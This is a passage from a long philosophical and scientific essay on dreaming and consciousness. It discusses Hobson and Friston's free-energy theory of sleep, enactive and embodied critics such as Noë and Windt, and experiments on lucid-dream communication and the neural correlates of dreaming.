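Why would a brain run its model when there is nothing to predict? Hobson and Friston's answer is that it can use the time to make the model simpler. The argument begins with surprise, which in this theory means how improbable a sensation is according to the brain's model. The brain can't calculate surprise directly, so it minimises free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise. Free energy has two parts:

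free energy = complexity − accuracy

Accuracy is how well the brain's current beliefs predict the sensations it receives. Complexity is how far the brain had to move from its earlier beliefs (the prior) to its present ones (the posterior). A model that explains every sensation but requires drastic changes in belief each time is accurate but complex, so its free energy may still be high. Hobson and colleagues put this the other way round, saying that the logarithm of the evidence for a model is its accuracy minus its complexity.

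Sleep suppresses sensory input, so the brain has no new data to predict accurately. It can still reduce its free energy by making its model less complex, adjusting its priors in light of what it learned during the day. Hobson and Friston compare this with scientists who have finished an experiment and then look for a simpler model that fits the results.

An invented example shows how the sum works. Suppose somebody moves into a house with unusually high steps. Let the unknown quantity be how much higher a step is than an ordinary one, in centimetres. In the morning, the person's brain expects a difference of 0, with a variance of 1. After a day of going up and down, it believes the difference is 2, with a variance of 0.25. If both beliefs are normal distributions (bell curves), the complexity is

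ln(s₀/s₁) + [s₁² + (m₁ − m₀)²] / (2s₀²) − ½

where m₀ and s₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, and m₁ and s₁ are those of the posterior. The standard deviations here are 1 and 0.5, so the day's learning costs

ln 2 + (0.25 + 4)/2 − 0.5 ≈ 2.32 nats.

(A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.) Overnight, with no stairs to climb, the brain moves its prior mean from 0 to 1.5. Measured from the new prior, the same belief costs

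ln 2 + (0.25 + 0.25)/2 − 0.5 ≈ 0.44 nats.

The belief about the steps has not changed, so neither has its accuracy, and free energy is about 1.88 nats lower. The next morning the person's foot will be more or less prepared for the stairs.

A prior that copied the day's belief exactly, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25, would reduce the complexity to zero for that belief, but it would work badly when the person visited a friend with ordinary stairs. Reaching an equally firm belief that the difference is 0 would then involve a complexity of 8 nats, compared with only about 1.44 from the more cautious prior. Statisticians call this problem overfitting, which means that a model fits the data it learned from but fails on other data. Hobson and Friston think sleep protects the brain from it. The brain forms many new connections between neurons during the day, and during sleep it adjusts their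 strengths and prunes the ones it can do without.

Dreams seem too elaborate to come from a brain that is simplifying its model of the world. Hobson and colleagues reply that complexity is a property of the model, not of the scenes it produces, just as a short set of rules can generate endless games of chess. Varied scenes may even be necessary, since a brain that rehearsed only a few would overfit to them. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because neither dull nor wild dreams would count against it.

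The theory also gives the dream itself little function. Revonsuo thinks that dreaming of an attacker helps because the dreamer practises escaping. Hobson and Friston think the benefit lies in the connections between neurons. They suggest that dreams may be by-products that contain no new information, which could be why people evolved to forget them. In 2012 they accept a reviewer's suggestion that sleep is an opportunity that some species exploit because nights are dark, and say that the brain does not strictly have to shut out the senses to get this benefit. The 2014 paper nonetheless treats sleep as necessary for reducing complexity.

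### The wake-sleep algorithm

Both papers point out that machine learning already had a method with a similar division of labour. Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Dayan, Brendan Frey and Radford Neal published the wake-sleep algorithm in 1995. It trains a network with two sets of connections. Recognition connections lead from data to their hidden causes, for example from an image of a handwritten 7 to the strokes that make it up. Generative connections lead from causes to data.

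In the wake phase, the network receives real images. The recognition connections infer the causes of each image, and the algorithm adjusts the generative connections so that those causes would be more likely to produce it. In the sleep phase, the network receives no images and runs its generative connections from the top down to produce its own. The algorithm then adjusts the recognition connections to recover the causes of these images more accurately. It can check the inferred causes against the true ones because the network produced every image from known causes.

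The comparison with sleep is looser than Hobson and Friston imply. The algorithm's sleep phase improves recognition and does not change the generative connections, whereas they propose that sleep simplifies the generative model. The algorithm does show that a system can learn by running its generative model without input, so such activity need not be useless. But it gives no reason to think that the activity is experienced. People wake from REM sleep and describe dreams, and without those reports we could not rule out that REM sleep, too, is only a useful calculation.

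### The self as agent

Hobson and his colleagues insist that the generative model includes a self that acts, partly because dreams are nearly always in the first person. They give the example of one of Hobson's own dreams, in which he watched a series of executions in a large, elegant apartment. He had arranged or at least approved them, and felt satisfied that they went so well, but then began to worry about the police. By the end he was holding a badly made rifle and wondering where to hide the parts. He never doubted that he was himself, though he didn't know who the killers or the victims were.

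Hobson's dream is good evidence for a self but weaker evidence for an agent. Hobson estimates that he mostly looked on for the first five or ten minutes, and he calls himself a detached voyeur. A dream can therefore have a first-person point of view without the dreamer doing very much, although even as an onlooker Hobson thought he was responsible for the events.

Their other reason comes from the theory and is stronger. What a person senses depends on how they move. If they turn their head to the left, everything they see shifts to the right, and a model that left out the turn would wrongly predict that the view stays the same. So a model that predicts a moving creature's sensations has to include the creature and its movements. Even a fetus, which has almost nothing to see, gets sensations from its eye muscles when it moves its eyes. Hobson and colleagues suggest that REM sleep lets the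 fetus learn this connection before it needs to look for things.

The argument applies to models that predict the sensations of something that moves. It doesn't follow that every model of a world needs an agent. For example, a weather model can be very good without representing a person.

### When inference becomes conscious

When a generative model reduces its errors, it infers the likely causes of its input. Hobson and colleagues propose that consciousness can, at some level, be equated with this inference. Much of the brain's inference never reaches awareness, so they can't mean that all inference is conscious, and they go on to ask which kinds are.

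They start with a reflex. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, neurons in the spinal cord respond to a departure from an expected position, much as a thermostat responds to a departure from a set temperature. One might say the reflex embodies an unconscious belief about where the leg should be. A higher level predicts a whole movement, so it represents the past and the future as well as the present. A level above that selects a movement and predicts how it will feel and look. Hobson and colleagues think beliefs at this level are much closer to conscious experience. A model that also distinguishes its owner's acts from other people's comes closer still to having a subject.

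This standard is more demanding than generating a world because it requires depth in time, a connection between movement and sensation, and selection among movements. A dreaming brain may well meet it, since on their account the brain still produces the predictions that would guide the body. They offer the standard as a plausible view rather than a result, and it has an obvious gap, since nothing in the mathematics of free energy explains why inference should start to be felt at one level and not another.

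Hobson and Friston describe their view as functionalist, meaning that it defines mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of. Revonsuo instead looks for a biological level of organisation. This difference matters to whether anything besides a brain could be conscious. Hobson and Friston also concede that REM sleep can't be necessary for consciousness if species without it are conscious.

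### Solms's objection

Hobson based his theory on the assumption that the mechanisms of REM sleep are the mechanisms of dreaming. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms disputed this in *Dreaming and REM sleep are controlled by different brain mechanisms* (2001). He argued that the brainstem mechanisms that control REM sleep can produce dreams only through a second mechanism in the forebrain, which probably uses dopamine. Other things can also activate the forebrain mechanism, so dreaming can occur without REM sleep.

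Much of Solms's evidence came from brain damage. He interviewed several hundred patients at a London hospital and compared their answers with scans of their brains. Patients reported a complete loss of dreaming after strokes in either the junction of the occipital, temporal and parietal lobes, towards the back of the brain, or the white matter deep in the frontal lobes. Old records of lobotomies, which cut frontal connections, contained similar reports. None of this damage is in the brainstem, which switches REM sleep on and off. Solms also cited the many dreams people report when woken from NREM sleep.

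Hobson gave several answers, some better than others. Hobson, Pace-Schott and Stickgold, in *Dreaming and the brain* (2000), reviewed studies of sleepers' reports and found clear quantitative differences between REM and NREM sleep. These differences are real, but we would also expect them if REM sleep were merely a very effective way of switching on a separate dream mechanism. Hobson also suggested that NREM dreams might come from REM processes too weak for the usual measurements to detect. Domhoff (2005) quotes Hobson's most extreme statement of this idea, that "all of sleep is REM sleep (more or less)". If any dream counts as proof that REM processes are present, the claim that REM sleep produces dreams becomes empty, because no dream could count against it.

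Hobson's reading of the brain damage is more persuasive. Solms's patients had lost regions that brain scans show to be especially active in REM sleep. So the damage may have removed the parts that carry out the synthesis while leaving the source of activation intact, which is consistent with activation-synthesis. Hobson and colleagues add that researchers would have to wake such patients during the night to check whether they have stopped dreaming or only stopped remembering their dreams.

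By 2009 Hobson described REM sleep as the state that correlates best with dreaming, and he allowed that dreams also occur to a limited degree in NREM sleep. Solms seems to have been right that dreaming and REM sleep are separable, at least in the sense that not every dream requires REM sleep. This weakens the original claim that dreams come from the brainstem. It is less of a problem for the version with Friston, because a forebrain that models the world could run its model in any stage of sleep in which it is active enough. Hobson and Friston say that their argument about complexity could also apply to deep NREM sleep, but then it no longer explains why the most vivid dreams should come from REM sleep.

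### Testing the theory

Hobson and Friston ended their 2012 paper with predictions specific enough to test, which counts in the theory's favour. If sleep turns down the weight of visual errors, cells in the first stages of the visual pathway should respond less strongly to their input around the time of an eye movement in REM sleep than they do in waking, and cells in higher visual areas should respond more strongly. Drugs that lower the amines in an awake animal should make its brain's response to an ordinary eye movement look more like a PGO wave.

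The evidence that Hobson and colleagues assembled two years later is less decisive. In a brain-scanning study, Hong and others found activity linked to rapid eye movements in sensory areas and in regions that help to combine the senses. They interpret this as the sleeping brain using the same systems as waking perception, which fits their theory well but would also fit almost any theory on which dreamers see things, including Revonsuo's. They also cite evidence that the brain in REM sleep still produces something like its waking response to an odd sound in a regular series. Many researchers take this response to signal prediction error, so the evidence supports the idea that the sleeping brain continues to predict. Neither finding shows whether the brain's model is simpler after sleep.

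The claim that waking consciousness depends on REM sleep throughout life is hard to reconcile with the effects of antidepressants called MAO inhibitors. These drugs can suppress REM sleep for long periods, and Hobson and Friston acknowledge that patients show no resulting deficit. They suggest that the drugs substitute for REM sleep by boosting the amines, which REM sleep normally allows to rest. This could be true, but a drug that rests a chemical system would not obviously also simplify the brain's model of the world.

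Patients who take these drugs had REM sleep while their brains developed, so they aren't evidence against its role in early life. To support that role, Hobson and colleagues cite experiments in which depriving young rats of REM sleep appeared to interfere with the development of the visual system. These experiments support the idea that early REM sleep helps build the brain, but a rat's visual system could develop abnormally without the rat being any less conscious.

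## Embodied and enactive critics: the dreamer is not a brain cut off from a body

Revonsuo, Hobson and Friston all describe a sleeping brain that produces a world with little help from the body. Sensorimotor and enactive theorists explain experience by what a whole creature does in its surroundings, so they have to show that dreams don't refute their theories. Jennifer Windt objects to both sides on more empirical grounds. She thinks the sleeping brain is less cut off from the body than they assume.

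### Seeing as a skill

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, ask why signals from the eyes lead to seeing and signals from the ears lead to hearing, when both are just nerve impulses. They answer that the two senses follow different rules, which they call sensorimotor contingencies, about how sensations change when a person moves. When the eyes turn, the image on the retina shifts and distorts, and when they blink it vanishes, but neither movement affects a sound. Turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and reaching the other.

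They compare the brain to engineers steering a remote-controlled submarine after a sea monster has mixed up the cables. The dials no longer make sense, but the engineers can work out which signals come from which instruments by pressing buttons and watching what changes.

An object's appearance also changes according to rules. A coin looks round from the front and elliptical when it tilts, and it takes up less of the view from further away. O'Regan and Noë think seeing the coin's shape consists in knowing how its appearance would change if the coin or the viewer moved. This knowledge is practical, like knowing how to ride a bicycle, and the viewer must be using it to guide thought and action.

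On this theory, the brain doesn't need a detailed internal picture of a scene because the perceiver can always look again. People feel they see everything at once because they see whatever they check, much as the light in a fridge always seems to be on. Noë (2006) concludes in *Precis of Action in Perception* that perception is a skilled activity of the whole animal, not a process in its brain.

### Can a dreamer use the skill?

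In a commentary published with O'Regan and Noë's paper, Revonsuo (2001) objected that a dreamer has nothing outside to look at again. Besides his general argument from REM sleep, he cited people who went blind later in life. They can no longer explore anything by sight, yet they occasionally have fully visual dreams, which are the only way they can still see colours or a loved one's face.

O'Regan and Noë reply that experience doesn't require movement, only knowledge of what movement would do. They say a paralysed person can see, provided that person once had some control over their visual input. They think dreamers have this knowledge too. The blind dreamers fit this reply, since they acquired the knowledge while they could still see. O'Regan and Noë also grant that the knowledge is, in some sense, in the brain, and they are "happy to accept" that brain activity during a dream is sufficient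 for the dreamer's experiences.

This concedes most of what Revonsuo wanted to establish, because if brain activity at the time is enough for a dream, then a person can be conscious without interacting with anything.

The concession also causes trouble for O'Regan and Noë's account of why experience feels sensory. They say that seeing a book on the table differs from knowing about a book next door because moving the eyes changes the input from the book on the table, and that book would grab the viewer's attention if it moved suddenly. A dreamed book has neither connection to the sleeper's eyes, but the dreamer still seems to see it. O'Regan and Noë could answer that the dreamer's brain implicitly assumes these connections, which is how they explain hearing a sound while keeping still. But a brain can make that assumption even when it is false, which makes the theory hard to distinguish from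 Hobson and Friston's, in which the sleeping brain predicts the sensations that movement would produce.

O'Regan and Noë's sensorimotor theory still requires more than generating a world. The philosopher Ned Block objected that someone could program the sensorimotor contingencies of a paralysed and almost blind person into a laptop, which obviously wouldn't see anything. O'Regan and Noë reply that the laptop wouldn't have the know-how they mean, because it is hard to see how a machine without a body could have it, and that the laptop would also lack thought and attention. Dreamers meet the requirement because they have spent years moving their eyes and bodies, so the concession to Revonsuo doesn't extend to a system that has never moved anything.

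### The sign that won't stay the same

Noë's second defence is that dreams don't really reproduce perception. He and O'Regan give the example of writing that changes every time the dreamer looks at it, because there is no real sign to keep the words the same between glances. They predicted that dreams would differ from waking experience wherever a person would need to check how things are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noë argued in 2004 that brain states are sufficient for dreaming but not for perceptual experience.

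The evidence for this instability was thin. O'Regan and Noë took the example from a personal communication by the dream researcher Stephen LaBerge, and they admitted they weren't experts on dreaming. *What should the sensorimotor enactivist say about dreams?* (2021) records the obvious reply from Noë's opponents, that some dreams are richly detailed and stable. One such dream would show that a brain can sometimes keep a scene stable on its own.

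Even if dreamed writing always changed, someone who seems to see a sign with changing words is still having a visual experience. The instability would show that the outside world helps keep experience steady, but not that experience is impossible without it.

Noë allows that brain states are enough for dreams, so his claim can't support a general theory on which all consciousness requires interaction with the world. It might still support a theory of perception, if seeing a sign involves the sign itself and dreaming of one doesn't.

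### Dreaming as imagining

Evan Thompson, one of the main enactive philosophers, gives the self a larger role than O'Regan and Noë do. *Sensorimotor subjectivity* (2012) criticises the sensorimotor account for neglecting the autonomy of the acting self and the awareness people have of their own bodies before reflecting on them. Thompson also has a different view of dreaming. He thinks it is a spontaneous form of imagining and that treating it as false perception is a mistake.

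This view resembles the Indian philosophy he draws on. In *Precis of Waking, Dreaming, Being*, Thompson (2025) explains that in this tradition consciousness apprehends the outer world through the senses during waking, and an inner world of mental images during dreams. He also argues that dreams depend on attention and lack the usual division between foreground and background. For example, if someone dreams of talking to a friend in a café, there may be nothing at the other tables until the dreamer turns round.

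Other philosophers argue that dreamers only imagine what they seem to believe. Ernest Sosa argues that a person who dreams of being chased by a tiger doesn't believe there is a tiger, but only imagines it. On his view, dreamers don't falsely believe they are awake either. Jonathan Ichikawa thinks both the imagery and the beliefs in a dream are imaginary. He points out that dream beliefs have no proper connection with perception, don't lead the sleeper to act, often contradict the person's long-held beliefs, and disappear without the person finding any reason to give them up.

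Failure to act on a dream belief is weak evidence that the belief isn't real, because muscle atonia would stop the sleeper from acting on a real belief too. Patients whose atonia fails do run or fight in their sleep, and their movements often match the dreams they report. Ichikawa's argument that dream beliefs come and go too easily to be real beliefs is better, although dreamers could also have real beliefs and reason badly about them.

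The evidence on whether dreams are imagined is mixed. A person can imagine a car without imagining it as any particular colour, so if dreams are imagined, we might expect some of them to have no definite colours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most people in follow-up studies said they dreamed in colour, and that they rarely described colours as indeterminate. It also cites a 2018 experiment in which LaBerge and colleagues recorded people's eye movements as they followed a moving object. Their eyes moved smoothly when they saw the object and when they dreamed of it in a lucid dream, but not when they imagined it, so in this respect lucid dreaming was more like seeing than imagining. Brain scans can't easily show whether dreams are perceived or imagined, because perception and visual imagery activate many of the same areas. Melanie Rosen suggests that dreams are partly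 hallucinated and partly imagined, which may well be right given how much they vary.

If dreams are imagined, the dreamer may still be passive, because imagining can be spontaneous as well as deliberate. Someone who pictures a room before moving the furniture is imagining on purpose, and if dreaming were like this, the dreamer would be actively making the dream. But imagining can also just happen to someone, like a tune that keeps playing in their head. On Thompson's view, dreaming is spontaneous imagining. Metzinger, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares both dreaming and mind wandering to breathing, because they usually go on without anyone intending them. Matthew Soteriou considers the possibility that dreamers passively imagine themselves being active. A dreamer might then seem to decide to run from a tiger without deciding anything.

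The imagination model therefore leaves open whether the dreamer does anything. It is a bigger problem for Revonsuo's use of dreaming as a model of all consciousness, since what is true of imagining a cup may not be true of seeing one. It doesn't affect the claim that people can be conscious without effective action, because somebody who lies still and imagines a beach is also conscious.

### Windt against the brain in a vat

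In a thought experiment, scientists keep a brain alive in a vat and stimulate it to give it the experience of a normal life. Some philosophers and scientists think dreaming is a natural version of this. On their view, the dreamer feels as embodied as a waking person, and this experience does not depend on the sleeping body. Windt calls this "cranial envatment" and rejects it, arguing in *Predictive brains, dreaming selves, sleeping bodies* (2018) that dreams are instead "weakly phenomenally-functionally embodied states".

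The phrase combines two claims. Phenomenal embodiment is the experience of having a body, which Windt thinks is sketchy in most dreams. Functional embodiment is the causal connection between that experience and the physical body, through the signals that reach the brain and the movements the brain produces. Windt thinks sleep weakens this connection without cutting it, and that its strength varies across dreams and across sleep stages.

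Windt's *Minimal selves, dreaming minds, and sleeping bodies* supports the first claim with dream reports. People often dream of moving, but they very rarely describe touch, pain, pressure, tickling or sensations from inside the body. Some amputees with a phantom limb dream that they have the limb back. They can see and move it, but they don't feel it, and the tingling and pain that often trouble them while awake are gone. In the most extreme cases, the dreamer has no body in the dream at all.

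Windt suggests that these may be the sensations a brain doesn't produce when it gets little input from the body. The thinness of the dreamed body would then be a sign of the real body's influence. But people may also leave such sensations out of their reports, just as someone describing their morning would probably mention missing the bus and not the feel of their socks. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask about touch directly and compare the answers with waking ones. Touch isn't always missing from dreams. A reader of Windt's article described a dream in which they grabbed things to find out whether they were dreaming and concluded that they were awake.

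Windt also finds traces of the sleeping body in common dreams. A dreamer who can't run from a pursuer may be registering that their legs are limp, and dreams of floating or falling may reflect the loss of contact with the body as sleep begins. Her favourite example is sleep paralysis, in which a person seems to wake up but can't move and feels a weight on their chest. The muscle atonia and shallow breathing of REM sleep would explain both sensations. The figure people meet during an episode seems to depend on their culture, since Carr and colleagues note that people in Newfoundland meet the Old Hag, people in Egypt a jinn and some Americans an alien.

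These explanations are plausible, but Windt fits them to the dreams afterwards. A theory that dreams express people's fears would explain the pursuer equally well.

Windt also offers a reason why the body should matter to a sleeping brain. Like Hobson and his colleagues, she holds that a brain needs a model of its own body to predict its sensations. She proposes that small movements during sleep, such as muscle twitches, let the brain sample the body and maintain this model. Dreamed movement would then be part of a very basic form of self-exploration that begins early in life.

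### Stimulating the sleeping body

Experimenters can test the body's influence more directly, typically by applying a stimulus during REM sleep and looking for signs of it in the dream report. Windt writes that the pressure cuff described above, which Tore Nielsen and colleagues used on sleepers' legs, often affected the dream. The strange shoes were sometimes painful and wouldn't come off, and some sleepers dreamed that they had trouble moving. Carr and colleagues add that the pressure made the dreamed body more bizarre. They also cite experiments in which spraying water on the skin, or making the sleeper's muscles contract with electrical pulses, changed how vivid dreams were or how much movement people felt in them.

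The state of the body before sleep can also affect dreams. William Dement and Edward Wolpert collected 15 REM dream reports from people who had drunk nothing for 24 hours, and five contained something related to thirst. The strength of this evidence depends on how often people who aren't thirsty dream about drinks.

Sights seem to enter dreams less easily. In 1965, Allan Rechtschaffen and David Foulkes taped sleepers' eyes open and held up lit objects, such as a book or a coffee pot, during REM sleep. Judges who tried to match the objects to the dream reports did no better than chance. But light and sound can enter dreams. Carr and colleagues quote a lucid dreamer who experienced the experimenters' flashing light as a hotter, brighter sun. Another was dreaming of a supermarket when the beeping began and took it for phone messages about what to buy. Windt cautiously suggests that stimuli to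 the body enter dreams more often than sights or sounds do, as her view predicts.

For the sense of balance, she relies on less direct evidence from flying and falling dreams. Some virtual-reality devices stimulate this sense, and Carr and colleagues suggest adapting them for use on sleepers. If such a device reliably made people dream of falling, that would be stronger evidence for her explanation than dream reports from undisturbed sleep.

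The stimulus never determines the whole dream. Carr and colleagues describe a video of a sleeping patient, a former smoker, who seemed to enjoy the sensor clipped to his finger as if it were a cigarette. The sensor caused the pressure on his finger, but his past as a smoker explains why he experienced it as a cigarette.

These experiments refute the strictest version of cranial envatment, which holds that dreams are completely independent of the body. But adding bodily stimulation can show only that it affects dreams, not that dreams need it. Testing whether they do would require removing the body's signals.

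### Cause or part?

Carr and colleagues conclude that the dreaming brain is in a circuit with the sleeping body. Revonsuo can accept this without giving up his theory. In *Consciousness as reality-modeling and world-simulation*, a section of *The Avatars in the Machine*, he and his colleagues distinguish the simulated world from the causal chains that modulate it. On this view, a pressure cuff is another outside cause acting on the simulation. It may explain why the dreamer's shoes hurt, but the experience of the shoes still consists of brain activity.

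This is a good reply, and Windt can accept it. She is interested in what causes dreams to be as they are and makes no strong claim about what dream experience consists in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks dreaming doesn't clearly favour either internalism, which places experience wholly in the brain, or externalism, which doesn't. She and Revonsuo do disagree about how isolated dreamers are and how fully they experience a body, and better dream reports and experiments could settle both questions.

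Enactivists have to resist the conclusion that consciousness happens in the brain. O'Regan and Noë compare the brain's role in consciousness to the heart's role in life. People need a beating heart to live, but the heart doesn't produce life, which is a whole organism's ability to breathe, grow, move and so on. They argue that the brain is likewise necessary for consciousness but isn't where it happens. The analogy shows that their position is coherent but not that it is true, and their own concession about dreams makes it harder to defend.

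Researchers could test the dispute by comparing dreams from periods of REM sleep when the sleeper is more and less isolated from the environment. Sleepers respond less to the outside world during bursts of rapid eye movements than in the quieter stretches between them. If experience partly consists in exchange with the environment, it should fade during the bursts. One study instead found that visual imagery was clearer and more vivid then, which favours Revonsuo, but others found no difference. The brain also still receives signals from inside the body during the bursts.

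A better experiment would record the brain activity that a pressure cuff on the leg causes during REM sleep, and then try to produce the same activity without the cuff by stimulating the brain directly. If sleepers still dreamed of painful shoes, the leg would matter only through its effect on the brain. If the dreams differed even though the brain activity was the same, that would count against Revonsuo's view. But no current technique could match the activity closely enough, so a difference would more likely mean that the match was poor.

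Even a perfect match wouldn't convince an enactivist who thinks that the whole living body is part of any experience, because the sleeper would still have a living body. If dreams stopped when all the body's signals were cut off, that wouldn't settle the question either. Dreams would also stop without a blood supply, and few people think that blood is part of what an experience consists in. The strongest evidence against this enactivist would be a dream in a brain with no body at all, but researchers would need a way to tell that it had happened.

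## When a sleeping brain is conscious and when it is not

It is difficult to tell whether a brain is having an experience, even when the person is asleep in a laboratory. Researchers wake people and ask, so they learn only what the person believes a few seconds later. The philosophers Norman Malcolm and Daniel Dennett used this reliance on later reports to question whether dreams are experiences during sleep at all. If they were right, the argument from dreamers to machines would fail at its first step.

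### Malcolm and Dennett

Malcolm's argument in *Dreaming* (1959) is about what the words "asleep" and "dreamed" mean. He thought that a person who is sound asleep can't judge, notice or feel anything, because if they did, we would say they weren't sound asleep. He also thought that our only test of whether somebody dreamed is whether they tell a dream on waking. He concluded that the further claim that an experience took place during the night has no clear sense, since nothing would count as checking it. He knew about the new research on REM sleep, and replied that scientists who used eye movements to work out when dreams occurred had adopted a new concept of dreaming.

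This ties the meaning of a word too closely to one way of checking whether it applies. People once recognised acids by their sour taste, and later tested for them with litmus paper without changing what they meant by "acid". Physiological measurements could likewise give us a second way to study the dreams people report in the morning.

Dennett's doubt is harder to dismiss because it is a hypothesis about the brain. In *Are Dreams Experiences?* (1976), he suggested that the sleeping brain might compose a dream unconsciously and put it straight into memory, like somebody recording a cassette with the loudspeaker off. On waking, the person would recall the dream for the first time and mistake it for something they had experienced. Dennett argued that the dreamer's memory can't rule this out, because the person would remember the same dream either way, but he didn't claim to know that it happens.

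He supported the idea with dreams that seem to lead up to whatever wakes the dreamer. In one of his own, he searched a long time for a neighbour's goat, and when he found it, its bleat turned into the buzz of his alarm clock. The match is no coincidence if his brain put the story together after the buzz began. But the search could have ended in many ways, and the buzz may only have shaped the ending of a dream already under way.

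### Questions and answers during REM sleep

Lucid dreamers can signal that they are dreaming while still asleep by moving their eyes, which REM sleep doesn't paralyse. Keith Hearne recorded such signals in England in 1975, and Stephen LaBerge did so independently at Stanford a few years later. Their volunteers agreed on a pattern of eye movements before going to sleep, made it during REM sleep when they realised they were dreaming, and after waking described having made it. If people first experience a dream on waking, they shouldn't be able to signal about it beforehand.

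In *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021) asked sleepers questions they couldn't have prepared for. Their answers make it much less plausible that a sleeper's signals are just a rehearsed habit, carried out without any experience. Four laboratories tested 36 participants. In one American session, a 19-year-old who had had only two lucid dreams before signalled that he was lucid. The experimenters asked him aloud for 8 minus 6, and within three seconds he moved his eyes left and right twice. He gave the same answer when they repeated the question. The German team sent sums in Morse code using flashing lights or beeps, and a French participant with narcolepsy answered yes-or-no questions by tensing muscles in his face.

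Most attempts failed. Participants signalled that they were lucid in only 26% of 57 sessions, and in those sessions the experimenters asked a question 158 times. They got 29 correct answers (18.4%), all from the same six people, and five wrong ones (3.2%). Raters couldn't agree on how to read the response in 17.7% of trials, and participants didn't respond in 60.1%. But guessing would have produced far more wrong answers than right ones, because each sum had at least four possible answers. Three sleep specialists, who didn't know when the questions had been asked, unanimously classed 26 of the 29 correct trials as REM sleep.

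These people understood a new question, remembered their instructions from before sleep, did a calculation and reported the result. When somebody awake does this, we take it as very good evidence that they are conscious. Malcolm could still insist that anyone who answers questions isn't sound asleep. If that is his definition, some people in REM sleep aren't sound asleep, and he can accept that they are conscious. A more interesting, physiological version of the objection is that parts of a brain might be in REM sleep while others are closer to waking. Konkoly and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and that standard sleep scoring doesn't capture such mixtures. Even so, a lucid dreamer's experience takes place before they wake up, contrary to Dennett's hypothesis.

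### Dreams that are not lucid

Lucid dreams are rare, and the people who have them know they are dreaming, so the experiments don't directly show that someone who dreams of missing a train, and believes it, is having an experience at the time. Konkoly and colleagues also tried to question sleepers who gave no sign of lucidity either during sleep or afterwards. Of 379 attempts, one got a correct answer, one got a wrong answer, 11 got unclear responses and 366 got no response.

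We can infer little from these sleepers' silence about whether they were conscious. Someone who doesn't know they are dreaming has no reason to follow a sleep researcher's instructions, and may hear the question as part of the dream or not hear it at all.

One German participant solved a sum, 5 minus 2, in a non-lucid dream. He dreamed that he was in bed in the sleep laboratory, where a lamp was beeping at him and his task was to solve sums. He answered correctly with eye movements, but after waking he remembered the problem as 6 minus 3. Other participants also misremembered what the experimenters had asked. Dennett was right that a dream report can misrepresent what happened during sleep. But this participant remembered the right answer and that he had given it, so his memory was a distorted record of something he had done while asleep.

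A single correct answer in 379 attempts can't settle whether ordinary dreams are experiences, and it might have been a lucky guess. A better reason to think they are is that lucidity comes and goes. According to Konkoly and colleagues, a dreamer may know that they are dreaming, then believe they are awake, then perhaps realise again that they are dreaming. If only lucid dreams were experiences, the scene would have to vanish from consciousness each time the dreamer forgot that it was a dream. Dennett could say that the dreamer fills in the missing parts from memory when lucidity returns. That is possible, but it requires the brain to compose the same scene sometimes with experience and sometimes without, and nothing else in the evidence suggests that it does. Experience during ordinary dreams is therefore a strong inference, while experience during lucid dreams is about as well established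 as experience in other people ever is.

### Comparing dreaming with dreamless sleep

If people are sometimes conscious during sleep and sometimes not, researchers can look for what changes in the brain. In *The neural correlates of dreaming* (2017), Siclari, Baird and colleagues compared awakenings that produced a report of experience with awakenings from the same stage of sleep that didn't. Comparing REM with NREM sleep would have been a poor way to find the change, because the two stages differ in many other ways. The team recorded brain waves with 256 electrodes and woke 32 people 233 times in total. They woke another seven people, whom they had trained to report dreams, 815 times in total.

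Before sleepers woke and reported an experience, slow activity (1 to 4 cycles per second) was weaker in a region at the back of the brain that the researchers called the posterior "hot zone", which covers parts of the occipital and parietal lobes. This happened in both NREM and REM sleep, even though the rest of the cortex behaves quite differently in these two stages. This could explain how someone can dream while most of their brain shows the slow waves of NREM sleep.

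The fast activity in trained sleepers also varied with what they had been dreaming about. Dreams with faces were associated with more of this activity in an area that helps people recognise faces when awake, and dreams with speech with more of it near Wernicke's area, which is important for understanding language. These results were only modestly significant, but they count against the idea that the brain composes the whole dream on waking, because the researchers measured the activity before the sleepers woke. They don't refute Dennett's other suggestion, since the brain might use the same area to compose a dream about a face unconsciously.

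Siclari and colleagues then tried to predict whether seven new people would report a dream when woken. A computer monitored the back of each sleeper's brain during NREM sleep, and the researchers woke the person when the activity crossed a threshold. After they discarded recordings with interference, 33 of 36 predictions of a dream and 21 of 26 predictions of no experience were correct, or 87% overall. The signal was unusually clear at these moments. Slow activity before waking was, on average, about ten times as strong when they predicted no experience as when they predicted a dream. The method would presumably do worse at moments chosen at random.

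Some blank reports are probably forgotten dreams, so a blank report alone doesn't show that experience was absent. In their DREAM database, Wong and colleagues record "no experience" when a person recalls nothing and has no impression that there was anything to recall.

In Siclari and colleagues' study, slow activity at the back of the brain was weaker before white dreams, whose content people had forgotten, than before blank reports. It didn't differ significantly between white dreams and dreams that people could describe. If every blank report came from a forgotten dream, we would expect blank reports to look more like white dreams. The comparison isn't conclusive, because slow waves might also prevent people from remembering that they had dreamed. Unconsciousness in dreamless sleep is therefore still an inference, but it is based on more than people's failure to remember dreaming.

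### How well the findings have held up

Later studies disagree about the hot zone. *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, a 2020 commentary, cites several partial replications. It also cites a study led by William Wong, in which blinded analyses found no significant difference in brain waves between awakenings with and without dream recall. That study was a simplified version of Revonsuo's Dream Catcher, with one team collecting the data and another analysing them. The commentary argues that repeatedly waking people produces unreliable results. In 2025, Stucky reported that there was still no consensus on the neural correlates of dreaming.

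Wong and colleagues' database, published the same year, provides a larger test. They trained a program to distinguish experience from no experience using three electrodes and the last 30 seconds before each awakening. Given a pair of awakenings, one with an experience and one without, the program ranked them correctly about 59% of the time in NREM sleep and 70% in REM sleep, compared with 50% for guessing. This supports the general claim that brain activity before waking carries information about whether the person will report an experience. The result is much weaker than 87%, but the figures aren't directly comparable, since three electrodes can't isolate a region as well as 256 and the test also included unclear cases. The test also wasn't fully independent, because one of its six datasets came from Siclari's study.

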